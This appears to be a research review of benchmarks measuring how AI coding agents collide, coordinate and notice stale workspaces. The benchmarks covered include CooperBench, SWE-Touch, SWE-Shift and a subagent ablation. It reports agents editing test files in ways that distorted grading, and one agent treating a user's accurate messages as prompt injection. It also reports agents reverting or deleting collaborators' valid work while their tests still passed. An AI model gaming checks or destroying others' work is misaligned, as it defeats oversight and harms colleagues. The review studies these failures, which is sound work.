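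OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 did each of the 36 tasks three times. In 105 of 108 blind runs (97%), the code worked alone, merged without a conflict and then failed. These failures affected all 12 helpers. With a message describing the finished change, 89 of 108 runs succeeded. The message worked in all 36 runs where the helper's return type had changed. It worked in all nine runs for `phone2numeric` but only three of nine for `urlencode`. When the script had added a required argument, the agent sometimes edited the helper itself and caused a textual conflict. Among runs that merged cleanly, 93% succeeded, which suggests that about a dozen of the 19 failures were textual conflicts. These are less dangerous than the original failures because Git reports them.

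The messages were better than agents would usually get. A template produced them from a completed change, so they were accurate and arrived in time. An agent halfway through its work could describe only its plans or an unfinished patch, and Xia and colleagues did not test such messages.

Most of these planted failures also don't meet the strict definition of a concurrency failure. The script never checks for callers, as with the careless renaming of `f_A`, so it would have broken the code even if it had run after the agent finished. Interference is therefore a wider category than concurrency failure.

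### Real pull requests and a grading error

For the third set, Xia and colleagues looked for collisions in Django's own history. They collected 685 accepted pull requests and formed 4,262 pairs that had at least one changed source file in common. For each pair, they went back to a version of Django that preceded both changes. They kept the pair only if the developers' patches merged without a textual conflict and the tests for each task failed before its patch and passed after it. This left 417 pairs. In a typical batch, 36% of candidates dropped out because of textual conflicts and 33% because the tests didn't behave as required on the older version, for example because that version already contained part of a solution.

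A model of the GPT-5 class then solved the tasks, and the first results showed a good deal of interference. Much of it came from the grading. Some agents had edited test files, which could prevent the official tests from being installed properly. The researchers had also run only each task's own tests on its separate patch, but both tasks' tests on the merged code. Suppose agent B's patch breaks an older function that only A's tests check. B's patch passes on its own, and the failure first appears after the merge, so it looks like interference even though B's patch alone caused it.

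Xia and colleagues corrected this by discarding the agents' edits to test files and running all the tests in every condition. Nearly all the interference disappeared. Only one of the 834 runs on the 417 pairs had a positive count, from a single failing test.

The correction may also have removed real failures. If A's patch breaks B's new feature after the merge, B's tests for that feature fail on the merged code. They also fail with A's patch alone, where the feature is missing, so the formula excludes them. Xia and colleagues describe no exception for such tests in the Django pairs. They must have counted differently in the planted tasks, because the tests there call functions that only the agent's patch provides, and the literal formula would always have given zero. For those tasks, they required only that the agent's code pass alone, merge cleanly and fail after the script's change. The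 1 in 834 and the 97% therefore probably come from different rules.

A separate check also suggests that the Django pairs contain few collisions. In the pairs the researchers examined, the developers' own patches passed all the tests when merged. The formula can't have excluded any collisions there, because there were no failures. But agents may solve the same tasks differently than the developers did.

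### How often does this happen?

How often parallel patches interfere depends on how often one agent changes something that another agent's new code relies on, and how often the combination fails when that happens. The constructed tasks measure only the failure rate, because the researchers included such a change in every run. If such changes occurred in 1% of task pairs, a failure rate of 97% would mean that about 1% of all pairs failed. If they occurred in 20% of pairs, about 19% of all pairs would fail.

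The Django pairs don't provide the missing number. Both pull requests in each pair had passed review and ended up in the same project, so the developers had probably dealt with any incompatibility. The filter for textual conflicts then removed many of the pairs whose changes were closest together. A pair also qualifies only if each agent's patch passes its own tests, and Xia and colleagues do not report how many of the 834 runs met this condition. If the model solved each task 70% of the time, only about 409 runs would have met it.

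GPT-5.5 failed in nearly every constructed task but showed no interference in 72 runs on the most closely connected Django pairs. Because the same model produced both results, the difference comes from the tasks, and possibly the counting rule, rather than from a better model.

Merges of human work suggest that the 1 in 834 is too low for changes that nobody has yet reconciled. Schesch, Featherman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Version Control Merge Tools*, repeated nearly 6,000 merges from Java projects in which both branches passed their own tests. With its default settings, Git left a conflict for a person to resolve in about half of them. It produced 2,748 correct merges and 157 that did not compile or failed a test, or one incorrect merge for every 17 or 18 correct ones. The researchers required each branch to pass only its own tests, much as in STALE's first grading procedure,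 but they examined hundreds of merges by hand and always found that the merge had caused the failure. At Uber, Ananthanarayanan and colleagues found a 5% chance that two changes to the same part of the code would together break the main branch when neither did alone.

Neither figure applies directly to agents. The Java branches often contained hundreds of changed lines, and people working on the same project may talk to each other or follow each other's work. Xia and colleagues say that a real estimate would require records of agents working in parallel, including their patches from before anyone reviewed or repaired them.

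All these counts also miss failures that no test covers. Schesch and colleagues measured 100 randomly chosen projects and found that the tests ran only 53% of the code on average. Da Silva and colleagues used software to generate extra tests for finding conflicts between merged changes, and their best combination of tools detected 9 of 28 conflicts. The problem affects single patches too. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025), newly generated tests showed that 29.6% of the agent patches that had passed behaved differently from the developer's. Not every difference is an error. However, a patch with an untested error can also make a later failure look like interference.

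### Failures that need three or more patches

STALE tests agents in pairs, but some failures appear only when more than two patches are combined. Suppose a program opens four connections to a database that allows nine, and three agents each add a feature that opens two more. The program opens six connections with any one patch and eight with any two, so testing every pair would find nothing wrong. With all three patches it opens ten, and the last connection fails.

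The interference count also works for larger groups. The grader merges all the patches and counts the tests that fail, excluding any that fail with a single patch alone. But a positive count doesn't show whether two patches were enough to cause the failure or whether it took more. Finding out requires testing smaller combinations, and their number grows quickly. Three patches have seven possible combinations, including each patch alone, and ten have 1,023. It is more practical to test all the patches together first and test smaller groups only if something fails. This can miss a collision between two patches if a third hides it, and the failure will then appear when someone removes the third.

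Before Uber launched a new version of its rider app, its engineers added hundreds of changes within minutes, and each had passed its tests. Together, the changes slowed the app enough to delay the launch considerably, and engineers spent several hours narrowing the cause to a short list of changes.

Ananthanarayanan and colleagues also measured how the risk grows with the number of changes. They counted a conflict when all the changes but the last worked together, the last one worked alone, and the whole group failed. The probability of a conflict was 5% for two changes to the same part of the code and 40% for 16. If the last change had an independent 5% chance of colliding with each of the other 15, the probability would be about 54%. This estimate based on pairs is too high here, even though it leaves out failures that need three or more changes.

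## Benchmarks where agents build features in one codebase at the same time

Xia and colleagues gave agents accurate messages about finished changes, but did not settle whether two agents could help each other while both were still working. Khatua, Zhu and colleagues at Stanford University and SAP Labs had studied this in January 2026 with *CooperBench*, a benchmark of 652 tasks in which two agents write code at the same time and can exchange messages.

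The tasks come from 12 open-source libraries in four programming languages. The researchers turned each of 34 pull requests into a feature for an agent to build, and wrote further features that developers might plausibly want in the same version of the project. This gave 34 pools of 2 to 12 features. Any two features from a pool make a task, so a pool of six provides 15 tasks. For each pool, the researchers also wrote a single solution that contains every feature and passes all the tests, which shows that every task can be solved. The features are small, averaging 52 changed lines, but the reference solutions for the two features conflict in 77% of tasks.

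A paired run has four steps:

1. Each agent gets a container with the same version of the project and a description of one feature. It can't see the other agent's files or description.
2. Both agents work at once, with up to 100 actions each. Either can send a message at any time, and the other receives it at its next step.
3. When both have finished, a program merges their patches.
4. The program runs the tests for both features on the merged code. The pair succeeds only if both features pass.

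In the solo runs used for comparison, one agent builds both features, so the solo and paired scores both require two working features. The gap between them therefore doesn't come only from multiplying two success rates. But the January scoring tests only the merged code, so when a pair fails, the two patches may have conflicted or one may have been faulty on its own.

### How merge repairs change the score

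If an ordinary merge doesn't produce code that passes, the program tries a union merge, which keeps both sides' lines wherever they conflict. This works if, say, each agent has added an import in the same place. It usually breaks the code if both have rewritten the same function. If the union merge fails too, a small language model rewrites the conflicting lines. The researchers trained it to fix trivial conflicts, such as different indentation, so that these wouldn't count as failures to cooperate. (The paper gives its size as 1.5 billion parameters in one place and 0.5 billion in another.)

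The small model's repairs make little difference. For pairs of GPT-5 agents that could exchange messages, 20.4% of tasks passed after an ordinary merge, 26.6% after the union merge and 27.9% after the repairs. The union merge raises the score more, putting it above what a team using Git's defaults would get. The program also uses the hidden tests to decide whether to try another merge, which developers couldn't do because they wouldn't have those tests.

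These repairs affect one of the paper's best-known findings, that messages don't help. After an ordinary merge, GPT-5 pairs passed 20.4% of tasks with messages and 13.9% without them. After all the repairs, they passed 27.9% either way. Messages had mostly prevented conflicts that a union merge could have fixed. They would still have saved some work for a team that sends every textual conflict to a person.

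### Scores of early-2026 models

Khatua and colleagues tested five models, all of which newer ones have since overtaken.

| Model | One agent, both features | Two agents, one feature each |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 26% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 36% | 14% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 22% | 13% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6% | 5% |

Across the five models, pairs completed 46% fewer tasks than single agents. The paper reports an average loss of 30% in its summary and 41% in its appendix, where it averages over levels of difficulty. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty. It was smaller on the hardest tasks partly because an agent that nearly always fails alone can't do much worse in a pair.

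### What the agents told each other

Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages. When an agent set out a plan in its first message, the patches conflicted 29% of the time, compared with 52% otherwise. Agents also mentioned specific line numbers more often in runs without conflicts. They were fairly good at agreeing on who would edit which lines, but worse at agreeing on what the code should do. In one case, two agents successfully divided up a file but never discussed which parameter values their code would use.

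The prompt probably encouraged this. It told agents to prevent merge conflicts, give exact line numbers and divide files into non-overlapping sections, but it didn't tell them to agree on function names, arguments or data formats.

Khatua and colleagues used GPT-5 to sort the failed runs by ten symptoms. Human experts agreed with its labels in 48 of 50 cases. The symptoms include duplicated work, incompatible designs, unanswered questions and promised code that never appeared. Repetitive status messages had a frequency of 14.7%. In one example, an agent relied on a stale read despite a warning. Agent A announced that it had renamed `edit_file` to `edit_files` and made it accept several files. Agent B replied that it would continue from the version it could see, and wrote code for a single file name. The merged program passed a list of names to a command that expected one, and the command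 failed.

The researchers then read 50 failed runs themselves and assigned each a cause.

| Cause | Share | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation | 42% | An agent heard about the other's work but carried on as if it didn't exist |
| Commitment | 32% | An agent didn't do what it had promised, or made promises the other couldn't check |
| Communication | 26% | Agents left questions unanswered or didn't share what the other needed to know |

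These shares represent 21, 16 and 13 of the 50 runs, too few to be confident of the ranking. All three categories describe how the agents behaved, and they add up to 100%, so the table can't show how many of the failures would still have happened if the agents had been able to read each other's code.

### Three agents, four agents and more

In a smaller experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Khatua and colleagues take this as evidence that larger groups coordinate worse. However, the documentation for *CooperBench* describes groups in which each agent has one feature. If the experiment was set up that way, each added agent brought another feature that had to pass, and success would have fallen even if coordination had not worsened.

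If agents succeed independently and two both succeed in 68.6% of runs, each has a success rate of √0.686, or about 83%. Three agents would then all succeed in 57% of runs, and four in 47%. The measured rates are 10 and 17 points lower, respectively.

Larger groups also contain more pairs of agents whose features can conflict. Two agents form one pair, three form three and four form six. If each feature worked 88.5% of the time and each pair of features was compatible 87.5% of the time, success would be 69% with two agents, 46% with three and 28% with four. This is close to the measured pattern, so conflicts between pairs could explain it even if larger groups were no harder to manage.

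Forty-six tasks are too few to settle the matter. Each rate has a margin of error of 13 or 14 percentage points, and the error in the two-agent rate carries over to the independence estimate. None of the three percentages corresponds to a whole number of successes out of 46, so they may be averages or come from different numbers of tasks.

In *When 20 Agents Fail to Sort*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested larger groups on a much simpler job. In their benchmark, MAS-BENCH, each agent sees one segment of a list, and the group must sort the whole list by broadcasting, messaging one another or using a shared store of values. Success dropped sharply as the groups grew. Agents had trouble managing shared state, following the same conventions and finishing consistently. Results improved when agents exchanged facts about the whole list early and verified the answer before committing it once,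 and the gains were largest with the shared store. Sorting demands little of any single agent, so a lack of individual skill is a less likely explanation for these failures than for those in the coding tasks, although a larger group still has more members who can make a mistake.

### Shared code and a lead agent

In May the CooperBench project published results for a newer model, GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex. This time the paired agents could fetch and merge each other's work through a shared Git repository. In a third arrangement, which the project calls a team, a lead agent and a member agent shared a task list and a folder, and the lead had to add the member's patch to its own and rerun the tests. The team also had a protocol, a set of commands for sending formal requests and replies, which a fourth arrangement left out.

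| Arrangement | Tasks passed | Success rate | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 362 of 652 | 56% | 3 min 50 s |
| Two agents with shared Git | 329 of 645 | 51% | 3 min 26 s |
| Team | 390 of 636 | 61% | 4 min 23 s |
| Team without the protocol | 403 of 651 | 62% | 4 min 6 s |

The team did better than one agent but took longer. The lead typically worked for another 2 minutes and 12 seconds after the member finished, so a large part of each run wasn't parallel.

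The table's scores can't be compared with January's to measure progress, because the project changed its scoring. The developer ProKil (2026) explains in *team-harness ablation report* that the project dropped the union merge because it sometimes let agents pass by luck. Now, if the patches merge cleanly, the program tests the merged code. If they conflict, as 79% of the teams' merges did, it tests the lead's patch alone against both features. A lead that has already combined the two features can still pass after a conflict, but two agents that can only exchange messages will nearly always fail, since neither has the other's code.

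Code that merged cleanly could still fail the tests. In a separate run on 50 tasks, CooperBench (2026) used a different agent program, mini-SWE-agent, for the same kind of team. Of the 40 pairs that merged cleanly, 22 failed the tests, for example because both agents had written the same helper function in different ways. The developers didn't test those patches separately, so some of the 22 may have been faulty before the merge. The instructions were also contradictory. The lead was told to merge the member's work, but agents were warned that doing so would make the automatic merge fail. The score was 58% with the contradiction and 53% without it.

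### Which differences are larger than chance

If we treat the arrangements as separate samples, the 5-point gap between one agent and two agents with shared Git is 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about 2, so it could be sampling error. The team's lead over one agent is 2.1 standard errors with the protocol and 2.3 without it. Both versions of the team lead shared Git by nearly 4 standard errors, and the difference between the two versions is negligible.

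Separate samples are the wrong model, however, because every arrangement faced the same tasks. Some tasks are easy for all of them and some are too hard for any, and these say nothing about which arrangement is better. A paired test, known as McNemar's test, uses only the tasks on which two arrangements had different results. If *b* tasks passed only with the first arrangement and *c* only with the second, the test calculates

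```
z = (b − c) / √(b + c)
```

and a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 counts as more than chance. One agent passed 33 more tasks than two agents with shared Git. That difference is significant if the two had different results on fewer than about 280 tasks. Completely unrelated results would differ on about 325, and results on the same tasks are rarely unrelated, so the gap is probably real.

Sixteen of the team's runs have no score, which makes its lead over one agent less certain. If all 16 failed, the lead shrinks to 28 tasks, which is statistically significant only if the team and the single agent had different results on no more than about 200 tasks. The version without the protocol leads by 41 tasks, which is significant unless the results differed on more than 430.

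Even the paired test is too optimistic here, since the 652 tasks use only 199 features. A pool of 12 features provides 66 tasks, and one very hard feature can cause 11 of them to fail. Resampling whole groups of related tasks is better. *Claim Plane* (2026), which tests a way of granting agents permission before they write, does this for 30 of the benchmark's feature pairs and runs each pair three times per arrangement.

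Results on the project's 50-task subset need even more caution. The same unmodified team setup scored 58% in one run and 50% in another. The developers treat differences of up to 7 points as noise, but 7 points is one standard error for 50 tasks, and the usual margin is two, or 14 points. The shared Git setup beat the single agent on this subset, by 28 tasks to 24, but the single agent did better on the full set.

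One difference on the 50-task subset is large enough to be statistically significant. According to CooperBench's *team harness ablation report*, pairs of GPT-5.5 agents passed 13 tasks when they could only exchange messages and 28 when they also had shared Git. The least favourable case for the test is that no task passed under both arrangements, and even then *z* would be 15/√41, or 2.3. Removing the shared folder from the team had a similar effect, reducing its score from 31 to 15.

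### Social skill or separate workspaces

In Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026), Diyi Yang, the senior researcher on the project, argues that a lack of social intelligence, not coding skill, holds agents back. Her colleague Hao Zhu adds that training doesn't teach models to use language socially. The failures may instead come from the experiment's design, which kept each agent in a separate workspace and combined their work only once, at the end, when neither could repair it.

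The best evidence for Yang's view is in the revised *CooperBench* paper, presented in October. The best models still failed on about half of the pairs in which each agent could build its own feature. Agents solved three in ten tasks, while pairs of human developers solved nine in ten under the same constraints, so separate workspaces don't make the tasks impossible for a competent pair.

The comparison with people overstates the social part of the problem, because agents also make more coding errors than people do on these tasks. GPT-5 failed more than half of the tasks when working alone. The figure of one half is more informative, but it may also include some ordinary mistakes, since an agent that builds a feature once may fail on another attempt.

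The results from May support the rival explanation. GPT-5.5 passed about twice as many tasks when its partner's code was available through Git. Both arrangements used the same model, so any lack of social skill was the same in both. In January's setup, an agent that received a message such as "I added the handler at line 50" couldn't check it. Khatua and colleagues themselves say that their examples have this limited view of the other agent's work in common.

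A small June experiment in CooperBench's *CooperAgents* (2026) supports the same conclusion. The developers looked for features that a single GPT-5.5 agent had built correctly but a group had broken. They found none in 28 pairs when the second agent started from the first one's finished code, and seven when agents worked in parallel and merged afterwards. The count probably misses some damage in the sequential runs, because the developers also saw second agents break the first agent's feature, and the count excludes those cases if the single agent had failed on that feature too.

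The benchmark's failure rates apply only to closely connected work, because the reference solutions for every pair of features edit at least one file in common. The June experiment also included ten pairs whose reference solutions merge without conflict, but the agents' versions conflicted in all ten. The agents had edited more of the shared code than necessary, such as import lists and the places where a program registers its features.

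Access to each other's code doesn't prevent every failure. Two GPT-5.5 agents with shared Git still did slightly worse than one agent. In *AgentRoom* (2026), where agents edit the same live files, the benefit came from claiming files and announcing progress, not from the shared files themselves. The revised *CooperBench* paper also lists trouble with version-control tools, a more technical than social weakness, among the main causes of failure.

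Newer models still have the problem. In November, Mediratta and colleagues found that telling an agent about its partner made no significant difference, and that letting the two exchange messages recovered only a small part of the loss. Together with the May results, this supports a narrower claim than Yang's: agents coordinate poorly when they have to describe their code to each other, and much of the loss disappears when one agent can read the other's code and is responsible for combining the two.

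## Whether an agent notices that its workspace has changed

Being able to read another agent's code helps only if an agent rereads the code after it changes. Two live agents are a poor way to test this, because the second one makes a different change at a different moment in every run. Several research groups have therefore replaced the second agent with a script that changes the project while the first agent works on a task. The researchers record whether the agent notices the change, finds the cause and repairs its work.

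A script can make the same edit for every model, and researchers can check beforehand that the task is still solvable after the edit. They can also run the task without the edit to see how often the agent fails. But a script doesn't base its edits on what it has read, so the test can't produce failures in which each agent relies on something the other then changes, like the canary on the bad image. The script also doesn't revise its edit after seeing what the agent has done. The test therefore measures how one agent copes with a stale read, which is only part of a collision.

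### Old functions from a project's history

*SyncMind* (Guo, Wang et al., 2025) formally defines when an agent is out of date. An agent is "out of sync" if it doesn't know about an update someone has made since it started, if its belief about the state of the project differs from the actual state, or if work based on that belief fails in the actual project. Read literally, this definition includes an agent that doesn't know someone corrected a typo in a file it will never need. The accompanying benchmark, SyncBench, is narrower because it includes only cases where the outdated code makes a test fail.

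To build an instance, the researchers take a Python function from a project's current version, go back through its Git history until they find a version that fails, and give the agent the project with that version in it. In half of the scored instances, the old function is a dependency that the tested module imports, so the agent has to trace the failure to another part of the code. The researchers extracted 24,332 instances from 21 projects, kept 8,461 after filtering and used 300 to compare models.

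The agent has 30 turns. In each one it can inspect the project, propose a solution or, in the collaborative version, question another model that knows the update history and the correct answer. Besides success, Guo and colleagues measure:

- whether the agent identifies the right file and function
- how often it succeeds once it has identified them
- what share of its turns it spends asking for help
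- how much of its allowance of turns and imaginary money it uses

| Model | Success alone | Success with a collaborator |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 19% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 7% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1% | 1% |

These scores are from models available in early 2025 and are little guide to current ones. The gap between finding a cause and repairing it may remain relevant for longer. With a collaborator, GPT-4o identified the right function in 35% of instances instead of 9%, but its success rate rose only from 4% to 8%.

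No model spent even 5% of its turns asking for help. In a separate trial, GPT-4o mini received complete repair instructions from a model that had seen the answer, and it succeeded 86% of the time. A real colleague would seldom have such instructions, so the result reflects the model's ability to follow directions more than what it could gain by asking for help.

SyncBench reveals little about whether an agent notices a change, because the old function is in place from the start and the agent's only task is to recover from it.

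### Edits that arrive halfway through

In *SWE-Touch*, Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) change the code while the agent is working. They justify this with an analysis of SWE-chat, a collection of real coding sessions, 59.0% of which contain repository changes attributed to the user.

The 59.0% figure shows that people and agents often write to the same project, but not how often an agent's files change while it is working. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents wrote more than 99% of the committed code in 41.1% of sessions, and people wrote some or all of it in the other 58.9%. The close match suggests that the 59.0% reflects who wrote the code, not when. A user may have written code before the agent started or after it stopped. The median turn in the Claude Code sessions lasts about 20 seconds, which leaves little time for editing during one. The developers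 also chose to publish their session logs, so they may not be typical.

SWE-Touch creates such changes in four steps:

1. Three models attempt each task, and the researchers look for lines that all of them edited or read.
2. A separate agent, which has the correct solution, writes a small edit near those lines containing a plausible mistake. The edits average seven changed lines.
3. Tests confirm that the edit doesn't solve the task by itself and that it conflicts with the correct solution.
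4. When the tested agent reads or changes the affected code, the script applies the edit, and a simulated user sends a message defending it. This happens up to three times per run.

The main experiment used 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench, and ran each task three times with and without the edits. Eight tasks had no usable edit, so on those the agent received only messages.

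| Model | Solved without edits | Solved with conflicting edits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.2% | 83.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 76.5% | 62.7% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75.7% | 66.2% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 75.2% | 70.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 74.8% | 63.8% |
| GLM 5.1 | 72.7% | 68.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 70.3% | 64.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 57.2% | 40.7% |

The average fall was 7.7 percentage points. Performance on undisturbed work didn't predict the size of the fall well. MiniMax M2.7 ranked third when undisturbed and lost 13.8 points, while GLM 5.1 ranked seventh and lost 4.3.

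Some of the individual losses are ordinary variation between runs. When each combination of model and task is scored by its majority result, 215 went from solved to unsolved and 71 went from unsolved to solved. Chance alone would move about as many in each direction, so up to a third of the losses may not have been caused by the edits.

In a control experiment, the script made a helpful edit that didn't finish the task. The average success rate of seven models fell by 0.1 points, compared with 7.2 points for the same models with conflicting edits. The interruption itself therefore did little harm. Tan and colleagues also examined 526 failed runs on tasks that the model had solved without edits. In 63.3% of those runs, the user's conflicting code was still active at the end.

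### Detecting, judging and rechecking

An agent can fail these tests by not noticing the change, by noticing it but misjudging whether it matters, or by knowing that something has changed and still not rechecking the work that depended on it.

Claude Opus 4.8 missed a change in one SWE-Touch run. Its task was to fix a crash when Django built an empty form, and the planted edit added an unwanted delete field to that form. The agent mistook the user's messages for a prompt injection (hostile instructions hidden in a tool's output). It searched the file for the line it already meant to fix, fixed it, and left three copies of the planted code in place. Ignoring instructions in a command's output is usually good practice, but here the agent also ignored accurate information about the file.

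GLM 5.1 misjudged a planted edit that it had displayed. Django had a bug that saved a renamed record to the default database even when the rename was meant for another one. The planted edit made the rename function stop early for every database except the default. GLM 5.1 corrected the save command, printed the file and ran the existing tests, but it kept the early stop, so its repair never ran on the databases that needed it.

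*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) has the clearest numbers on whether agents recheck what they have read. Agents answered 40 questions from a folder of documents. A script put a false statement in a document and restored the true one as soon as the agent had read the document. GLM 5.2 answered all 40 questions correctly when the documents didn't change, but only 15 when they changed without notice. A bare alert that the file had been modified raised this to 23. The agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after the alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. The agents chose whether to reread, so part of this gap may come from differences between the questions.

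Liu and colleagues also built software that replaces outdated text in the agent's context or makes the agent reread it. With this software, GLM 5.2 answered all 40 questions correctly. But the software doesn't correct plans or summaries the agent has already based on the old text, so an agent that planned a feature around an outdated value may still follow that plan after the value in its context is corrected.

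Some agent software detects changes for the model. The editing tool in *Orchestral AI* (2026) refuses to edit a file that has changed since the agent last read it. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) describes a stricter system, which rejects a write if any file the agent has read has since changed. CoAgent notifies agents of changes. A benchmark score obtained with this kind of software doesn't show whether the model would have noticed the changes by itself.

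### The same run with and without a change

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent work for a while, saves its history and workspace, and then continues twice from that point, once with a change and once without. If the agent fails only in the run with the change, an earlier mistake can't be the sole reason. The benchmark has 120 scenarios of 12 kinds, each with nine possible moments for the change. In some scenarios, a collaborator edits the code the agent is working on or something that code depends on. In others, the tools, running processes or requirements change.

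All 17 systems did worse after a change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of unchanged continuations and 25% of changed ones, and Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 62% to 18%. These drops can't be compared directly with those in SWE-Touch, because a changed run succeeds only if the agent also looks at the current state before its first edit after the change, completes any required recovery steps and looks again after its last edit. An agent that doesn't look fails even if its code is correct. The two continuations can also differ by chance, and Huang and colleagues don't report a comparison of two unchanged continuations to measure this.

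Scores also varied widely between kinds of change. When a collaborator changed something that the agent's code depended on, GPT-6 Astra received credit in 57% of cases, either for succeeding both with and without the change or for finishing before it arrived. No system received credit when the tools or session changed, or when the agent had to replace outdated evidence. The changes may not have caused all of these failures, because GPT-5.6 Sol also failed the continuation without the change in all four published cases of these two kinds.

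One of the separate checks tests whether the agent preserved other people's work. In a Django scenario, a collaborator added functions that control when the program may combine two database operations. GPT-5.6 Sol used them at first, then deleted them while fixing the original problem. All 39 of the task's tests passed, and only the preservation check caught the deletion.

An agent that reverted every outside edit would do well on SWE-Touch, where the foreign code is wrong, but would fail many SWE-Shift scenarios by destroying valid work. Claude Opus 4.8 often removed SWE-Touch's edits with Git commands that restore or set aside changes, which is risky in a directory where other agents have uncommitted work. To measure judgement, a test has to include both edits that an agent should keep and edits that it should remove, without labelling them.

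The timing of the change also matters. GPT-6 Astra's rate of credited cases was 20 points lower when the change came at one of the three latest moments than at one of the three earliest. It may have had more finished work to recheck by then, but some weaker models did slightly better with late changes.

### From human edits to agents' edits

SWE-Touch's simulated user tells the agent who made the edit and insists that it is correct. Agents have reason to defer to a user, which may help explain why they kept so much faulty code. But edits made without a message also lowered success, by 1.0 to 9.5 points in a smaller trial with four models. Messages without edits had little consistent effect.

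Another agent's edit usually arrives without an explanation or a user's authority, so the next agent may misread its purpose. Mediratta and colleagues found transcripts in which agents mistook a predecessor's work on a separate requirement for a failed attempt at their own task. They measure the damage in three ways. Survival is the share of the first agent's added lines that remains at the end. An overwrite is a handoff in which the next agent removes at least half of the lines just added. A redo occurs when one agent removes at least three of another's lines and the other puts them back on its next turn. A script that makes a fixed edit and has no task of its own can't produce a true redo. Because these measures track only the text, they count a harmless rewrite as a loss.

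Agents' edits can also arrive much faster. In *AgentRoom*, every write is immediately visible to the other agents, and the software merges simultaneous writes within two seconds. If other agents change a file once a minute on average, an agent that spends two minutes generating text will miss at least one change 86% of the time. Rereading the file once is not enough, because the file may change again while the agent rechecks its work.

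The benchmarks barely test how agents handle a series of different changes. SWE-Shift makes one change per run, and the main SWE-Touch experiment repeats the same edit. Tan and colleagues used several different edits on 25 longer tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, where the average loss grew from 3.9 points with one edit to 6.7 with five. On 25 tasks from another benchmark, DeepSWE, the loss stopped growing after three edits. Replaying a real agent's recorded edits at their original times would make the pace and volume of changes realistic and keep the tests repeatable, but the recorded agent still couldn't respond to what the tested agent does.

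## Comparing the same agent with and without parallel helpers

A scripted edit tests only how one agent copes with a change. Several coding products let a main agent start subagents, which take over parts of the task and often work in the same directory. To see what happens when these agents work side by side, researchers can give such a product the same task twice, once with subagents and once without, and compare the results.

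Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, call the resulting change in accuracy and cost "workflow lift". They hold the model, tools, step limits and scoring constant, but caution that their data don't establish what any single mechanism caused. In one system they tested, agents discussed math problems instead of editing files. Of 371 answers, 36 went from right to wrong between the first agent's answer and the group's final one, and 6 went from wrong to right. A group can therefore do worse than one agent even when there are no files to overwrite.

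### The same 354 tasks in both modes

*When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared Codex running GPT-5.4, Kimi Code running Kimi K3 and Claude Code running Claude Opus 5. The researchers selected these models in July. Each product attempted 354 tasks with subagents and again without them. The 2,124 runs cost about $20,800 at standard prices.

The tasks include 100 short bug fixes from SWE-bench Verified. The other 254 are much larger and come from four benchmarks:

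- RepoZero: rebuild existing code in JavaScript or Rust
- NL2Repo: build a Python library from a written specification
- ProgramBench: rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy that the agent can run but not read
- LoopsBench: complete a series of development jobs that depend on one another

Both runs of a task used the same model, prompt, environment and time limit. With the feature off, the main agent could not start subagents. For Claude Code, the researchers turned the feature on with a setting called ultracode. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows*, the agent then plans a workflow (a script that directs subagents) for every substantive task, and each request uses more tokens and takes longer. The setting therefore pushes the agent to delegate, so some of Claude Code's losses may come from delegating small jobs that one agent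 could have finished alone.

### Large losses and small gains

The table gives the percentage of tasks each product solved, first without subagents and then with them.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Codex | Claude Code | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 100 | 71 → 71 | 83 → 59 | 77 → 59 |
| RepoZero | 150 | 40.0 → 40.7 | 42.7 → 26.7 | 37.3 → 38.7 |
| NL2Repo | 26 | 34.6 → 57.7 | 57.7 → 65.4 | 57.7 → 46.2 |
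| ProgramBench | 50 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| LoopsBench | 28 | 21.4 → 25.0 | 7.1 → 21.4 | 25.0 → 25.0 |

Of the 354 tasks, the number solved fell from 164 to 122 for Claude Code and from 155 to 136 for Kimi Code, but rose from 146 to 154 for Codex. Li and colleagues used an exact McNemar's test and corrected for running three tests, since each one adds another chance of a false alarm. The declines for Claude Code (corrected p = 0.0000005) and Kimi Code (p = 0.013) are statistically significant, but Codex's gain is not (p = 0.23).

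Claude Code solved four more of the 28 LoopsBench tasks with subagents than without them, and it failed none that it had solved without them. If subagents made no difference, all four changes would go in the same direction with probability 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%, so this gain could be luck. The score without subagents was also low. In *LoopsBench* (2026), Claude Code with the older Opus 4.7 solved at least 17% of the full benchmark, and an agent with that success rate would solve two or fewer of 28 tasks about one time in eight.

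The drop on SWE-bench Verified is much harder to attribute to chance. Claude Code solved 29 tasks only when it worked without subagents and five only when it worked with them. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about four times in 100,000.

### One run of each kind

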